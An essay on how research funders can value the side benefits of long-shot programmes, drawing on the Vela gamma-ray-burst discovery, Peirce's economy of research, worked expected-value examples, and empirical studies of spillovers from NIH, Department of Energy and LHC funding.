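The US Air Force began launching the Vela satellites in October 1963 to develop ways of checking that countries kept to a treaty they had signed against testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere or in space. Ray Klebesadel of Los Alamos took charge of the X-ray and gamma-ray instruments in 1965 and later co-wrote an account of the work, *A Brief History of the Discovery of Cosmic Gamma-Ray Bursts* (Bonnell and Klebesadel, 1996).

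The designers worried that someone might hide the first flash of a bomb by exploding it behind a shield or on the far side of the Moon, so they built the gamma-ray detectors to pick up delayed radiation from the debris cloud as well. By coincidence, this also allowed the detectors to record how a natural gamma-ray burst rises and falls.

Klebesadel and his colleagues kept files of events that had triggered the detectors but clearly weren't bombs. In 1969, he and Roy Olsen went back through these files and found an event from 2 July 1967 that looked real. The satellites in use in 1967 couldn't time it precisely enough to show where it came from.

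The next satellites could. They flew in pairs on opposite sides of an orbit 250,000 kilometres across, a distance that light covers in about 0.8 seconds. A burst from a source in line with the two satellites reaches one of them 0.8 seconds before the other, while a burst from directly to the side reaches both at once. In general

delay = (d / c) × cos θ

where d is the distance between the satellites, c is the speed of light and θ is the angle between the source and the line joining them. The new satellites could time the start of a burst to about 0.2 seconds, which gave the angle to within about 10 degrees. By combining several pairs of satellites, the team could narrow the source down to one or two directions and rule out the Sun and the Earth. They published 16 bursts in 1973.

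The Vela programme deserves credit for finding gamma-ray bursts first, but perhaps not for everything people learned from them. Tom Cline and Upendra Desai at NASA soon confirmed the discovery with data from a detector meant for studying solar flares. They or someone else might have found the bursts within a few years without Vela, although it is easier to notice something in your data after another team has announced it.

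### Four kinds of serendipity

People call many different things serendipity. Yaqub started from the archive of the sociologist Robert Merton, compiled 118 examples, and sorted them by whether researchers were looking for something specific and by what kind of problem the discovery solved. He named the four types after the writer Horace Walpole (who coined "serendipity" in 1754), Merton, the science administrator Vannevar Bush and the economist Paula Stephan.

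| Type | What researchers were doing | What the discovery solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Working on a defined problem | A different problem | Buchner wanted to extract proteins from bacteria, and found that yeast extract ferments sugar without any whole cells |
| Mertonian | Working on a defined problem | The same problem, by an unexpected route | Goodyear spent years trying to make rubber withstand heat, then accidentally let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
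| Bushian | Working on no particular problem | A problem people already had | Fahlberg was studying the general properties of sugar when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands, and so discovered saccharin |
| Stephanian | Working on no particular problem | A problem that came up later | Benedictus dropped a flask that cracked but held together, and later used the idea for safety glass in cars |

Only the Walpolian type is clearly a side benefit, provided that it adds to knowledge. Goodyear's accident led to what he had been looking for, so its value was primary. The other two types are harder to classify because the research had no definite aim to compare the findings with. Vela is closest to the Walpolian type, but the satellites gave astronomers a new problem more than they solved a different one, since nobody knew what caused the bursts.

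The types also overlap. Fahlberg's research looks untargeted if you don't know that a sugar importer had set up the programme. Yaqub required only that his examples be plausible, so we can't use them to estimate how common each type is or how large side benefits are, which economists have tried to measure. The examples do weaken the popular argument, made by Bush, that accidental discoveries are a reason not to direct research towards particular goals, because directed research produces such discoveries too.

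### What the observer has to know

Louis Pasteur said that chance favours only the prepared mind, and gave Oersted as his example. Anyone could have seen the compass needle move, but Oersted knew where the Earth's magnetism should have kept it. Observers can notice that a result is unexpected only if they already have an expectation. Similarly, Klebesadel knew enough about what a bomb should look like to recognise that the 1967 event wasn't one.

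An observer doesn't need a theory of a new phenomenon to discover it. Theorists had predicted both pulsars and the faint radiation left over from the early universe, but the people who discovered them didn't know about the predictions. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson detected the radiation as noise they couldn't remove from their antenna, and understood it only after contacting other physicists. In such cases, it may be enough for observers to know their instrument well and know whom to ask about a signal they can't explain.

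Expert knowledge can hinder discovery. Specialists believed that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach, but the pathologist Robin Warren kept seeing them in tissue samples. His colleague Barry Marshall failed for months to grow them, because the laboratory threw away culture plates that showed no growth after two days. The bacteria grew when someone left the plates in the incubator for five days over Easter.

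Good research routines can therefore matter as much as a researcher's talent. Copeland, a philosopher at Delft, complains that most philosophical accounts of discovery either place all the important steps in the researcher's mind or start after the chance encounter. At Los Alamos, the encounter was possible because Klebesadel's team kept a file of events that were no use for finding bombs.

### What helps and what gets in the way

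A programme is more likely to produce surprises if its instruments respond to a wide range of conditions, a property Fischer calls broad sensitivity. Radio astronomers discovered pulsars in 1967 because their recorders could register unusually rapid changes. Broad sensitivity is the best available answer to what Fischer calls modal uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what results are possible, because researchers can build instruments that would detect results they hadn't imagined and so couldn't plan for.

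Designing an experiment to allow for unexpected findings often makes it less precise. The muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab measured one property of the muon more precisely than anyone had before, and was designed to do nothing else. If physicists need that measurement most, it would be foolish to sacrifice precision for a possible surprise. Equipment made of separate, replaceable parts is an easier compromise, because scientists can adapt it after they learn something new.

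Very tight control can also hide effects. Many biologists measured how well bacteria and the viruses that infect them survive ultraviolet light, and most kept the lighting constant. Two who were less careful, and sometimes left their samples near a window, discovered that daylight changes the survival rate. The biologist Salvador Luria recommended slightly untidy experiments for this reason, as long as the experimenter knows where the untidiness is and can trace an odd result back to it.

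Contact with other fields helps serendipity because the person who sees something may not be able to explain or use it. Yaqub suspects that close-knit, uniform groups make serendipity less likely. Funders can also discourage it. Fischer cites the philosopher Chris Haufe's argument that funding agencies favour hypothesis tests because the risks and importance of such tests are easier to assess, which puts exploratory work at a disadvantage.

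One would expect secrecy to block side benefits by keeping out people with other questions, but sources disagree about whether the Vela discovery was ever classified. Los Alamos National Laboratory says it was declassified before publication. Bonnell and Klebesadel say that neither the data nor the discovery was ever classified, and that the four-year delay was mostly for checking, since the early satellites produced many false alarms. Klebesadel was there, so his account is probably more reliable. But unclassified data can still be hard to get. In a first-person account on the University of Chicago's *Multiwavelength Astronomy* site, an interested outsider recalls that even the physicist Edward Teller couldn't get the analysis opened to people beyond Los Alamos, so the two of them "were left to speculate".

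Unpublished failures are a particular problem for anyone who hopes side benefits will make up for a missed aim. If the cell simulation fails and the team publishes nothing, its imaging methods will help only the team itself. These losses are hard to document because discoveries that were never made leave no record. A funder counting on by-products could require the team, as a condition of the grant, to release its methods, its raw data and an account of what didn't work.

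## How side benefits enter the calculation

A funder who expects a programme to leave behind useful instruments or data still has to decide how far these benefits make up for a poor chance of success. Some philosophers treat the choice of research as an economic problem and compare what people can expect to learn with what the research will cost. Side benefits are easy to add to this comparison, but a funder can easily count the wrong ones or count the same one twice.

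### Peirce's economy of research

The economic approach goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher who also worked for the United States Coast Survey. His *Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research* (1879, reprinted 1967) addresses how to divide limited effort among several problems. As Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013) explains, his answer was that the last unit of effort should bring the same benefit on every problem. If another week would teach you more about a planet's mass than about its orbit, you should move a week from the orbit to the mass, and keep moving time until moving more would gain nothing. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, suggests that this short paper may have been the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

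In a passage reprinted online as *§23. Economy of Research* (2004), Peirce observes that as information becomes fuller and more precise, its value rises more and more slowly while its cost rises faster and faster. So at some point a scientist should stop, even though there is more to learn. His example in *§14. The Evaluation of Exactitude* is a survey of the route from San Francisco to the Mission of Dolores. The surveyor had measured one part of the route very precisely and at great expense, but the figure for the other part was a driver's guess. The precision was wasted because the total distance was no more certain than the guess.

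Peirce also had a way of valuing by-products. He thought knowledge that leads to other knowledge is worth more in proportion to the trouble it saves in getting that other knowledge. If the cell simulation's imaging method saves five laboratories a year's work each, it is worth about five laboratory-years, whatever happens to the simulation. This method is practical, but it works only for knowledge that people already wanted and would have worked for. Astronomers couldn't have used it to value the old Parkes recordings when they made them, because nobody was looking for fast radio bursts then.

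### Expected gain minus cost

Fischer gives Peirce's idea as a formula for the pursuitworthiness (PW) of a research project R:

PW(R) = EEG(R) − C(R)

EEG is the expected epistemic gain and C is the cost. To find the expected gain, you list the possible outcomes, multiply the gain from each one by its probability if the project goes ahead, and add up the results. The probabilities are the evaluator's own, so two competent people may disagree about them. In a search for a new particle, for example, the chance of a discovery is the chance that the particle exists multiplied by the chance that the experiment would detect it if it did. If both are 50%, the chance of a discovery is 25%.

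Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, gives a more detailed version for choosing which hypotheses to test. In the simplest case, the hypothesis is either true or false, and scientists end up accepting it, rejecting it or suspending judgement, which makes six possible outcomes. Scientists who start out undecided gain by accepting a truth or rejecting a falsehood, lose by accepting a falsehood or rejecting a truth, and neither gain nor lose if they remain undecided.

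Suppose a hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true. Learning that it is true would be worth 100 points, and learning that it is false would be worth 10. The test never misleads anyone, but it can be inconclusive. It gives a clear answer 50% of the time if the hypothesis is true, and 80% of the time if it is false. The expected gain is

(0.1 × 0.5 × 100) + (0.9 × 0.8 × 10) = 5 + 7.2 = 12.2

More than half of this value comes from the chance of showing that the hypothesis is false. Peirce similarly argued that an improbable hypothesis can deserve an early test if it can be ruled out quickly. Either answer counts as primary value, as in the search for the Higgs boson. So before using side benefits to justify testing an improbable hypothesis, a funder should check whether a clear negative result would be valuable enough on its own.

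By-products don't fit easily into either version. Fischer's broad sense of "epistemic gain" covers them, but the formula attaches every gain to a particular outcome of the experiment. Fischer acknowledges Vijay and Arrabito's objection that this leaves out long-term benefits that don't come from any specific result, such as the later uses of a genome database.

### Adding side benefits

One way to include by-products is to split the expected gain into two parts. This split is an extension of Fischer's formula, and neither Fischer, Nyrup nor Peirce proposes it:

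V = pG + S − C

V is the overall value of the programme, p is its chance of meeting its aim, and G is the value of meeting it. C is the cost, which for Peirce included "money, time, energy, thought", as *Reflections on Peirce's Concepts of Testability and The Economy of Research* (2022) quotes him. S is the expected value of the side benefits:

S = sum of (chance with the programme − chance without it) × value

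You work this out for each side benefit separately, and then add up the results.

The safest method is to calculate S as if the programme had failed, and to include in G anything extra that success would bring. In the earlier example, the imaging method had a 10% chance of appearing without the simulation programme, 40% if the programme failed and 80% if it succeeded. If the programme has a 20% chance of success, the overall chance of getting the method is 48%, so running the programme adds 38 percentage points. Only 30 of these are a side benefit. The other 8 come from the 20% chance that success will add a further 40 points, so they belong with the main aim in pG. A funder who also includes them in S counts them twice.

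Even a programme with almost no chance of meeting its original aim can be worth continuing if S is larger than C. In the late 1980s physicists tested a proposed "fifth force", about 1% as strong as gravity and with a range of around 100 metres. By the end of 1990 they regarded it as refuted. Nyrup, who takes the case from Allan Franklin, says some of them kept experimenting, mainly to refine their techniques. The expected gains were modest and might not have justified building the equipment, but it was already in place and cost little to keep running.

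### A worked example

Suppose the funder receives two more proposals about the virus, both of them long shots. Programme A aims to explain why some people never catch it, and has a 20% chance of succeeding. Programme B aims to predict how the virus will mutate, and has a 10% chance. Success would be worth 100 points in either case, and each programme costs the equivalent of 10 points. On their main aims alone, they score

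A: (0.2 × 100) − 10 = 10

B: (0.1 × 100) − 10 = 0

Without side benefits, A is clearly better, with 10 points, while B only breaks even. But B's team would also build a large archive of virus samples. The funder expects side benefits worth 18 points from B and 5 from A, so B leads by 18 to 15 overall.

These gross figures include benefits that would have happened anyway. Suppose hospitals already plan to collect most of the same samples, so that 12 of B's 18 points and 2 of A's 5 are replaceable. Once the funder counts only the net side benefits, A scores 13 and B scores 6.

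The funder might also doubt the estimates themselves. Suppose that similar programmes in the past produced gross side benefits worth 6 points on average, and that people were bad at predicting which ones would produce more. It then makes sense to move each estimate most of the way towards 6. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and in its simplest form the calculation is

adjusted estimate = average + reliability × (original estimate − average)

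The reliability is 1 if the estimates are perfectly accurate, and 0 if they carry no information about how one programme differs from another. With a reliability of 0.25, A's gross estimate rises from 5 to 5.75, while B's falls from 18 to 9. A then leads by 15.75 to 9.

Now suppose that a closer look at A's plan lowers its estimated chance of success to 10%, the same as B's. The main aims no longer favour either programme. Because only the net side benefits now separate the two, they should decide the choice, and they favour B by 6 to 3.

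| What the funder counts | A | B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aims and costs only | 10 | 0 | A |
| With gross side benefits | 15 | 18 | B |
| With net side benefits | 13 | 6 | A |
| With gross side benefits, shrunk towards the average | 15.75 | 9 | A |
| With net side benefits and equal chances of success | 3 | 6 | B |

### Benefits that every programme has

Suppose that A and B would each train four students equally well. This adds the same number of points to both scores, so it can't change which one is higher. Nyrup proves that subtracting the same amount from the expected value of every option leaves their order unchanged. So training students is a reason to prefer B to A only if B would train more of them or train them better. Much of what applicants promise cancels out in the same way, since nearly every programme produces papers, data and experienced staff.

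Benefits that all research programmes share, such as training, can still be a reason to fund research, since nobody gets trained if the money is left unspent. A government choosing between research and roads should therefore count the training, though a research council choosing between two laboratories can mostly ignore it.

Shared benefits also matter when programmes differ in size. Nyrup considers ranking hypotheses by expected gain per unit of cost. On this measure, a programme that yields 40 points for a cost of 20 ranks higher than one that yields 5 points for a cost of 5. But if each also produces a further benefit worth 10 points, the small programme ranks higher, with 3 points per unit of cost against 2.5. This is the right result if the same money could pay for four small programmes and produce the further benefit four times. If people can use the benefit only once, the large programme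 is still better.

Nyrup finds it more promising to treat the budget as a fixed limit and look for the set of hypotheses, among those the budget can cover, with the highest expected gain. This also avoids the need to express costs and knowledge in the same units.

### Benefits that would have come anyway

Peirce had already noticed that some kinds of knowledge can replace others, so having one kind makes the other less worth acquiring. An archive of virus samples is worth much less to people who already have a good one.

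The main aim can be replaceable too. Suppose that other teams have an even chance of explaining why some people never catch the virus, whatever the funder does. A's expected contribution to the main aim then falls from 20 points to 10 in the original example, where A has a 20% chance of success. With net side benefits included, A now scores 3 and B wins with 6, as long as nobody else is close to predicting the mutations. A funder who subtracts replaceable side benefits but not replaceable main aims will tend to favour fashionable questions that many others are already working on.

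The formula for S also relies on the assumption that the value of one side benefit doesn't depend on the others. If A and B would both build archives of the same samples, a funder who backs both programmes shouldn't count both archives at full value. But the two programmes might be worth more together than separately if researchers could match A's blood samples with B's virus samples. Peirce considers information that is useful only when combined with other information in *§23. Economy of Research*, and Nyrup allows for the same possibility when scientists test two hypotheses together.

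### How far to trust the estimates

B's gross side benefits are 13 points higher than A's. Shrinkage multiplies this difference by the reliability, so at 0.25 it falls to 3.25. B trails A by 10 points on the main aims, so it comes out ahead only if the reliability is above about 0.77. The average of 6 affects both programmes equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. A funder comparing two similar programmes therefore needs the average only to decide whether either is worth the money. If the programmes are of different kinds, their averages may differ and affect the ranking.

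An estimate far above average usually reflects both an unusually good programme and someone's excessive optimism, which is why the adjustment cuts B's estimate by 9 points while raising A's slightly. A funder who simply picks the highest estimate will often pick the one with the largest error. Applicants also choose which by-products to mention. Peirce ends his *Note* by warning that the theory applies to people who are trying to find the truth, and that the economics are "entirely different" when they want personal distinction.

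A reliability of 0.25 means that a quarter of the variation between estimates reflects real differences between programmes, and the rest is error. This figure is invented, and a real funder should estimate reliability from the record of past predictions.

The same applies to estimates of the chance of success. If the funder has little evidence that A's chance is twice B's, A's lead on the main aims should shrink too. Shrinking only the estimates of side benefits makes sense if side benefits are harder to predict than success. That seems likely for discoveries nobody has thought of yet, but less so for an instrument the team must build before it can start work.

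A funder making both corrections should subtract the replaceable benefits first, then shrink the net figures towards the average net benefit. The reverse order can give absurd results. Subtracting 12 replaceable points from B's adjusted estimate of 9 would leave −3, even though the original estimate of 18 included those 12 points. With equal chances of success and a reliability of 0.25, shrinking the net side benefits reduces B's lead from 3 points to 0.75 but doesn't reverse it.

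### Gains that come too late

It also matters when a benefit arrives. If the virus is likely to cause a pandemic within five years, a method that takes ten years to develop will not help against it, though it may help against the next one. The funder can allow for this by multiplying each gain by the chance that it will arrive in time. In the case where A and B were equally likely to succeed, B led by 6 to 3. If B's archive has only a one-in-three chance of being ready before the pandemic, and A's side benefits arrive immediately, A leads by 3 to 2.

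Side benefits are especially likely to come too late, because somebody else usually has to find a use for them, as happened with the Parkes recordings.

A deadline can also make a side benefit more valuable. Suppose the imaging method would appear in 2030 with the simulation programme and in 2040 without it. If doctors will need the method in 2035, they will have it in time only with the programme, even though it would eventually appear anyway. A funder with a deadline should therefore compare the chances of having the benefit by that date with and without the programme.

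Existential risks are risks to humanity's survival or long-term future. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that it is often better to leave narrowly targeted work on them until later, because people working long before a danger arrives can't see clearly what it will require. But he also argues that building up a field, or changing its direction, can be more valuable when done early. If he is right, side benefits such as trained researchers and adaptable instruments should probably count for more when a danger is distant than when it is close.

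Delay can also prevent a gain altogether. Fischer points out that scientists may avoid a project that will take very long to produce significant results, because it does little for their careers, and that the work will end if too few join. In applied research, waiting for an answer can itself do harm. For example, withholding a verdict on a new drug may keep it from patients for longer.

### Knowledge that does harm

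Knowledge can also make people worse off. While trying to predict how the virus will mutate, researchers in Programme B might discover which mutations would make it spread faster, and someone could use this to make a weapon. The discovery would still be an epistemic gain, so a funder who counted only epistemic gains would have to count it in B's favour. Nyrup distinguishes epistemic pursuitworthiness from practical pursuitworthiness, which also takes moral and political goals into account. For a practical decision, the funder should give harmful knowledge a negative value in S.

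If B increases the chance of a serious misuse by 2 percentage points, and the harm would be equivalent to losing 200 points, B's score drops by 4 points. When the two programmes are equally likely to succeed and arrive in time, B therefore falls from 6 to 2, below A's 3. As with benefits, only the increase in the chance of harm counts, so B adds little danger if another laboratory is about to publish the same mutations.

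But even knowledge that will come out eventually can do more harm if it comes out early. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues have argued for "differential technology development", which means advancing technologies that reduce risk ahead of those that increase it. By the same reasoning, finding the dangerous mutations is less of a problem if an effective vaccine against them already exists. AI safety researchers face a similar problem when a method for studying models also helps developers make them more powerful.

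Shrinkage can hide the risk of rare disasters. If past virus research has done little harm, moving the estimate for B towards the average will make its risk look close to zero. But the record might contain no disasters simply because they are rare. When someone can describe a credible way for a programme to cause extreme harm, it seems wiser to examine that risk separately.

### What the numbers can't settle

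The points in these examples are artificial. As Fischer says, an exact calculation would require a common unit for knowledge and money and a complete list of outcomes with their probabilities, and it is doubtful that anyone has these for basic research. Duerr and Fischer argue that the economic approach can still help without them. If two ideas would take the same effort, the one with the higher expected gain is better, and if they promise the same gain, the one that takes less effort is better. If they differ in both, someone has to weigh the gains against the effort, and competent people can reasonably disagree about the result.

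When the costs are equal, a funder can use chances of success instead of points. A's 10-point lead on the main aims was the same as an extra one-in-ten chance of success. So the funder can ask whether B's additional side benefits are worth giving up that extra chance of explaining why some people never catch the virus. A virologist could answer that question, though it still takes judgement.

A funder can't list unforeseen benefits, but could add an allowance for them based on what similar programmes have produced. If every programme gets the same allowance, it can't affect the choice between two programmes that cost the same. The allowance should differ only when there is a reason to expect more unforeseen benefits from one programme, for example because its instruments can detect a wider range of things.

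Even foreseen outcomes can turn out to be worth more or less than expected. The discovery of the Higgs boson was a major achievement, but it disappointed many physicists because it gave no sign of physics beyond their existing theory. Research can also change the standards by which people judge it. Fischer's example is Galileo's telescope observations, which didn't seem worth pursuing by the standards of Aristotelian physics but helped to overthrow it. Fischer compares this to decisions such as becoming a parent, which can change what a person wants from life. Szymon Miłkoś has suggested that scientists should record their private judgements about what is worth pursuing, so that others can examine them. Such records could help funders find out how reliable the judgements are, though they wouldn't remove the uncertainty.

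As Fischer explains, DiMarco and Khalifa propose obligations and prohibitions that critics can use to assess what scientists work on, without adding up every consideration. If a question has some important feature, some of the scientists who are capable of pursuing it should do so. For example, scientists who could develop a vaccine in a pandemic would be open to criticism if none of them tried. If a question has a serious enough flaw, such as requiring an experiment that would make animals suffer unnecessarily, no scientist should pursue it. Other considerations can override both kinds of rule.

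Their approach wouldn't help much with the choice between A and B. Few side benefits are important enough to oblige anyone to pursue a programme, and if neither programme is obligatory or forbidden, the funder still has to choose. Duerr and Fischer also object to limiting obligations to scientists who already have the right capabilities. If nobody can tackle a question yet, what matters is how much it would cost to learn how. This helps explain why training, which makes later programmes cheaper, can be a valuable side benefit.

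Prohibitions seem more useful for harmful knowledge, because a funder may be able to recognise an unacceptable risk without quantifying it. A funder can also combine the two approaches by ruling out the unacceptable programmes first and then comparing the rest. But Fischer raises the case of a vaccine that scientists can develop only by harming laboratory animals. The obligation to develop the vaccine then conflicts with the prohibition on harming animals, so someone still has to weigh the benefit against the harm.

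## How large and how predictable side benefits are

The figures in the virus example were invented. A real funder would want to know how large side benefits usually are, and whether anyone can predict which programmes will have more. The funder can't learn either from success stories. Dyevre (2024) mentions vertical farming, which builds on technologies that NASA developed in the 1990s to grow plants in space, but adds that many people see such cases as cherry-picked.

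Economists have studied large numbers of grants and found that research often benefits fields other than the one it was funded to advance. There is much less evidence that anyone can predict which programmes will benefit other fields more than others do.

### What economists count

Economists usually measure spillovers, which are effects of research outside the field or purpose the funder had in mind. A side benefit is one that doesn't depend on the programme's success. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a cancer institute that funds a study of how cells divide in frog embryos, which may also help people who study how tissue regrows. That help would be a spillover, but it isn't a side benefit if it depends on the study finding out how the cells divide. If the study fails but leaves behind a technique that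 only cancer researchers use, the technique is a side benefit but not a spillover.

A programme's spillovers may be larger or smaller than its side benefits. Spillovers show how far the results of research spread, which is only a rough guide to the benefits that would remain if a programme failed.

### Medical grants and company patents

Azoulay and colleagues wanted to know how many patents companies obtain because of grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research. They linked grants made between 1980 and 2005 to the papers that acknowledged them, and those papers to the company patents that cited them up to 2012. They didn't assume that a grant for one disease would lead to patents for the same disease, or that the patents would follow within a certain time.

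These links show that companies use NIH research, but not that the money made a difference. If the NIH hadn't paid for the research, a company might have done it instead. To allow for this, Azoulay and colleagues also counted company patents that cited similar research, whoever had paid for it. If public money just replaced private money, this wider total wouldn't rise with NIH funding.

The NIH might also give more money to areas where companies were about to obtain many patents anyway. To address this problem, Azoulay and colleagues estimated the effect of extra money using windfalls created by the NIH's funding rules. Committees organised by scientific topic score the applications, but institutes organised by disease fund them in order of rank until the money runs out. Applications just above the cut-off are probably about as good as those just below it. Suppose that five applications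 in tumour physiology, for $2 million each, fall close to the cancer institute's cut-off. If each had an even chance of being funded, tumour physiology would get $5 million on average. If three are funded, it gets $6 million, and the extra $1 million has little to do with how promising the area is.

An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to an estimated 2.7 more company patents. The standard error is about 1.4, so the true number could be close to zero or above five. A comparison that doesn't use the windfalls gives a more precise estimate of 3.2, but it relies more on the assumption that NIH money doesn't follow promising areas. Together, the two estimates make it unlikely that the grants have no effect.

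The result also depends on how you divide the credit. When several research areas contributed to a patent, Azoulay and colleagues usually gave each a fraction of it. On that basis, $10 million was associated with about 2.5 patents that cited the funded research directly. When they gave every area full credit, the number rose to 18.4. But full credit makes sense only if the patent would have been impossible without each area's contribution, and patents cite 14 papers on average.

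About half of the patents were for other diseases, so counting only those for the funded disease would miss many of them. An extra $10 million for one disease led to 1.4 patents that were mainly about that disease and 2.2 that were mainly about others. These are separate estimates, so they don't add up to 2.7, and they are too imprecise to show that the second number is larger.

### What patents miss

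A patent that cites a paper is decent evidence that someone found the paper useful. But companies also learn from NIH research by hiring people who trained on it or by talking to scientists at conferences, and neither produces a citation. The wider count of related patents captures some of this, but it misses clearer concepts and negative results that save other scientists time, unless these eventually contribute to something a company can patent.

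Patents also vary greatly in importance. Even after twenty years, fewer than 5% of NIH grants had produced research cited in a patent for an approved drug. Azoulay and colleagues estimate that the patents from an extra $10 million in grants might add up to $30 million to companies' market value, but this doesn't measure how much anyone learned.

### Papers about other diseases

Papers are closer to what scientists mean by a gain in knowledge. In *Unexpectedness in medical research*, Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 91,000 NIH grants awarded between 2008 and 2016. The NIH labels its grants by disease or research area, and the researchers trained a computer model to label the resulting papers the same way. They then compared the paper's labels with the grant's in 1.25 million grant-paper pairs.

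In 70% of the pairs, the paper had at least one label that the grant lacked. Grouping labels that mean nearly the same thing, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", reduced the figure to 58%. In 11% of the pairs, the paper and its grant still shared no label after this grouping.

To check the model, two experts classified 38 pairs of grants and papers by hand. They confirmed 18 of the 19 pairs in which the model had found an unexpected disease, and they found an unexpected disease in 4 of the 19 pairs in which the model had not. So the model doesn't seem to overcount unexpected diseases, although the sample is small.

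Studies of particular diseases give similar results. Yaqub, Coburn and Moore (2023), in *Knowledge spillovers from HIV research-funding*, examined 118,493 papers from NIH grants for HIV research and classed 62% as spillovers. The share fell to 40% when they discounted topics close to HIV. *Cross-disease spillover from research funding* covers 337,573 pairs of grants and papers for four diseases and also finds that most cross from one disease to another.

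Counting papers doesn't show what would have happened without the grants, though. A scientist who used an HIV grant to write about tuberculosis might have written the same paper with a tuberculosis grant. The 1.25 million pairs that Aslan and colleagues studied involve only about 716,000 papers, so many came from more than one grant. A paper that looks like a spillover from one grant may be what another grant was for. A funder should therefore treat the 58% as a measure of how often research crosses between fields, not of net benefit.

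### Energy grants

In *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, Myers and Lanahan (2022) measured spillovers without relying on citations. They studied US Department of Energy grants to small firms. Some states add their own money when a local firm wins one of these grants, so two firms with equally good projects can receive different amounts because they are in different states.

The National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5* describes an earlier version of the study, in which Myers and Lanahan matched the wording of the department's calls for proposals to classes of patents to see which technologies the department was trying to advance. They then used differences between states with and without matching grants to allow for the possibility that the department had picked technologies in which patenting was already growing.

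For every patent that the grant recipients produced, others who benefited from spillovers produced three more, many in technologies quite different from those the grants were meant for. The study's design captures even undocumented influences. But the estimate would be misleading if states that match grants also help technology firms in other ways that the study doesn't adjust for. The recipients were small firms, which do more applied work than most university laboratories, so the ratio may not hold for basic research.

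A gain in one field can also come at the expense of another, if the money attracts people who would otherwise have worked there. In *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?* (2025), Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues ask whether Department of Energy funding brings more people into science. They point out that if the supply of inventors barely responds to demand, subsidies for innovation might just raise the wages of highly skilled workers. In that case, some of the training and research that a funder credits to a programme would be a transfer from somewhere else.

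### The Large Hadron Collider in euros

*Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider* (Florio, Forte and Sirtori, 2016) estimates the collider's costs between 1993 and 2025 at €13.5 billion, excluding scientists' salaries, and its benefits at €16.4 billion. The expected surplus is €2.9 billion, with about a 90% chance that the benefits exceed the costs.

| Benefit | Approximate value | Basis of the estimate | Kind of gain |
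|---|---|---|---|
| Training of students and young researchers | A third of the benefits | Higher earnings later in life | Knowledge and skills, measured by pay |
| Free software | €3.3 billion | What users would have paid to buy or write something similar | Partly a research tool, partly commercial |
| Profits of suppliers | €2 billion | Extra sales to other customers after high-tech orders | Commercial |
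| Visits, news and websites | €2.1 billion | Travel costs and people's time | Cultural |
| The public's wish to know | €3.2 billion | A survey of 1,027 university students | Primary value |
| Outside papers that cite the collider's papers | Very small | The cost of scientists' time | Knowledge |

Training is the clearest side benefit in the table, because students would have learned to build detectors and analyse data even if the collider had found nothing. But *The Social Value of Dark Energy* (2023) warns that the size of this benefit is speculative, since much of it lies in the future. What these students learned at CERN is also hard to separate from the talent that got them there.

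The direct value of the physics hardly enters the calculation. Florio and colleagues assume that the papers written by the collider's own scientists are worth as much as those scientists' pay, so they leave both out. They also assign zero value to any unpredictable uses of the discoveries. This is a reasonable way to avoid guessing, but it means we can't tell from the total whether the physics itself was worth doing. They come closest to pricing knowledge in the survey, which asked students how much they would pay each year, up to €2, for research at the collider.

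Florio and colleagues consider what would have happened without the collider, but more convincingly for costs than for benefits. They attribute only 10% of certain administrative and overhead costs to the collider, reasoning that CERN would have had most of these anyway. The benefits still exceed the costs even if that share rises to 75%.

The software estimates are less reliable. One of the programs, GEANT4, simulates how particles pass through matter, and medical researchers use it to study radiation damage. For each research centre that used GEANT4 without having helped to develop it, Florio and colleagues counted the program's entire development cost, around €35 million, as a saving. For each centre that had helped, they counted about €0.5 million. But without GEANT4, several centres would probably have shared a replacement, and some might have done without one. The total saving they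 attribute to GEANT4 is about €2.8 billion, almost as large as the whole expected surplus.

### Why a large average isn't enough

Large average side benefits are a reason to fund research, but they don't help a funder choose between two programmes that would produce them equally. Side benefits can guide that choice only if the funder can tell in advance how they will differ between the programmes.

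Large differences in side benefits between programmes should affect a funder's choice only if the funder can predict them at least partly. Suppose half of all programmes will produce side benefits worth 20 points and the other half none, but nobody can tell which are which. Every programme then has an expected side benefit of 10 points, so the funder can ignore side benefits when choosing.

Suppose instead that programmes with a new type of instrument produce 4 points on average, while the rest produce 1. If half of the programmes have the instrument, the overall average is only 2.5 points, but the funder can gain 3 points on average by choosing a programme with the instrument over one without it.

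Statisticians can separate the two kinds of variation. If Y is the side benefit a programme actually produces, and X is what the funder can observe beforehand, then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

Here E[Y | X] is the average side benefit of a group of programmes that look the same to the funder. The first term on the right is the variation between these groups, and the second is the variation within them. The funder can use only the first to choose between programmes. When half of the programmes produce 20 points and half produce none, the total variance is 100, but the first term is zero. In the example with the new instrument, the first term is only 2.25, but the funder can use all of it.

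### Differences a funder can see

The kind of grant doesn't seem to help much in predicting side benefits. Aslan and colleagues found that grants for clinical research or for particular diseases were slightly less likely to produce papers in unexpected categories. Grants that answered a targeted call from the NIH were slightly more likely to do so, which counts against the idea that directing research prevents surprises. According to *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017), a news report on another study by Li, Azoulay and Sampat, basic and applied grants also lead to patents about equally often.

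The differences between fields are larger. About 15 years after funding, more than 60% of grants from the NIH's institute for allergy and infectious diseases had produced research cited in a patent, compared with 20% of grants from its institute for mental health. A funder could learn of this difference from past records. However, these figures include patents for the disease the grant was meant to address, and Azoulay and colleagues caution that innovation is easier for some diseases than for others.

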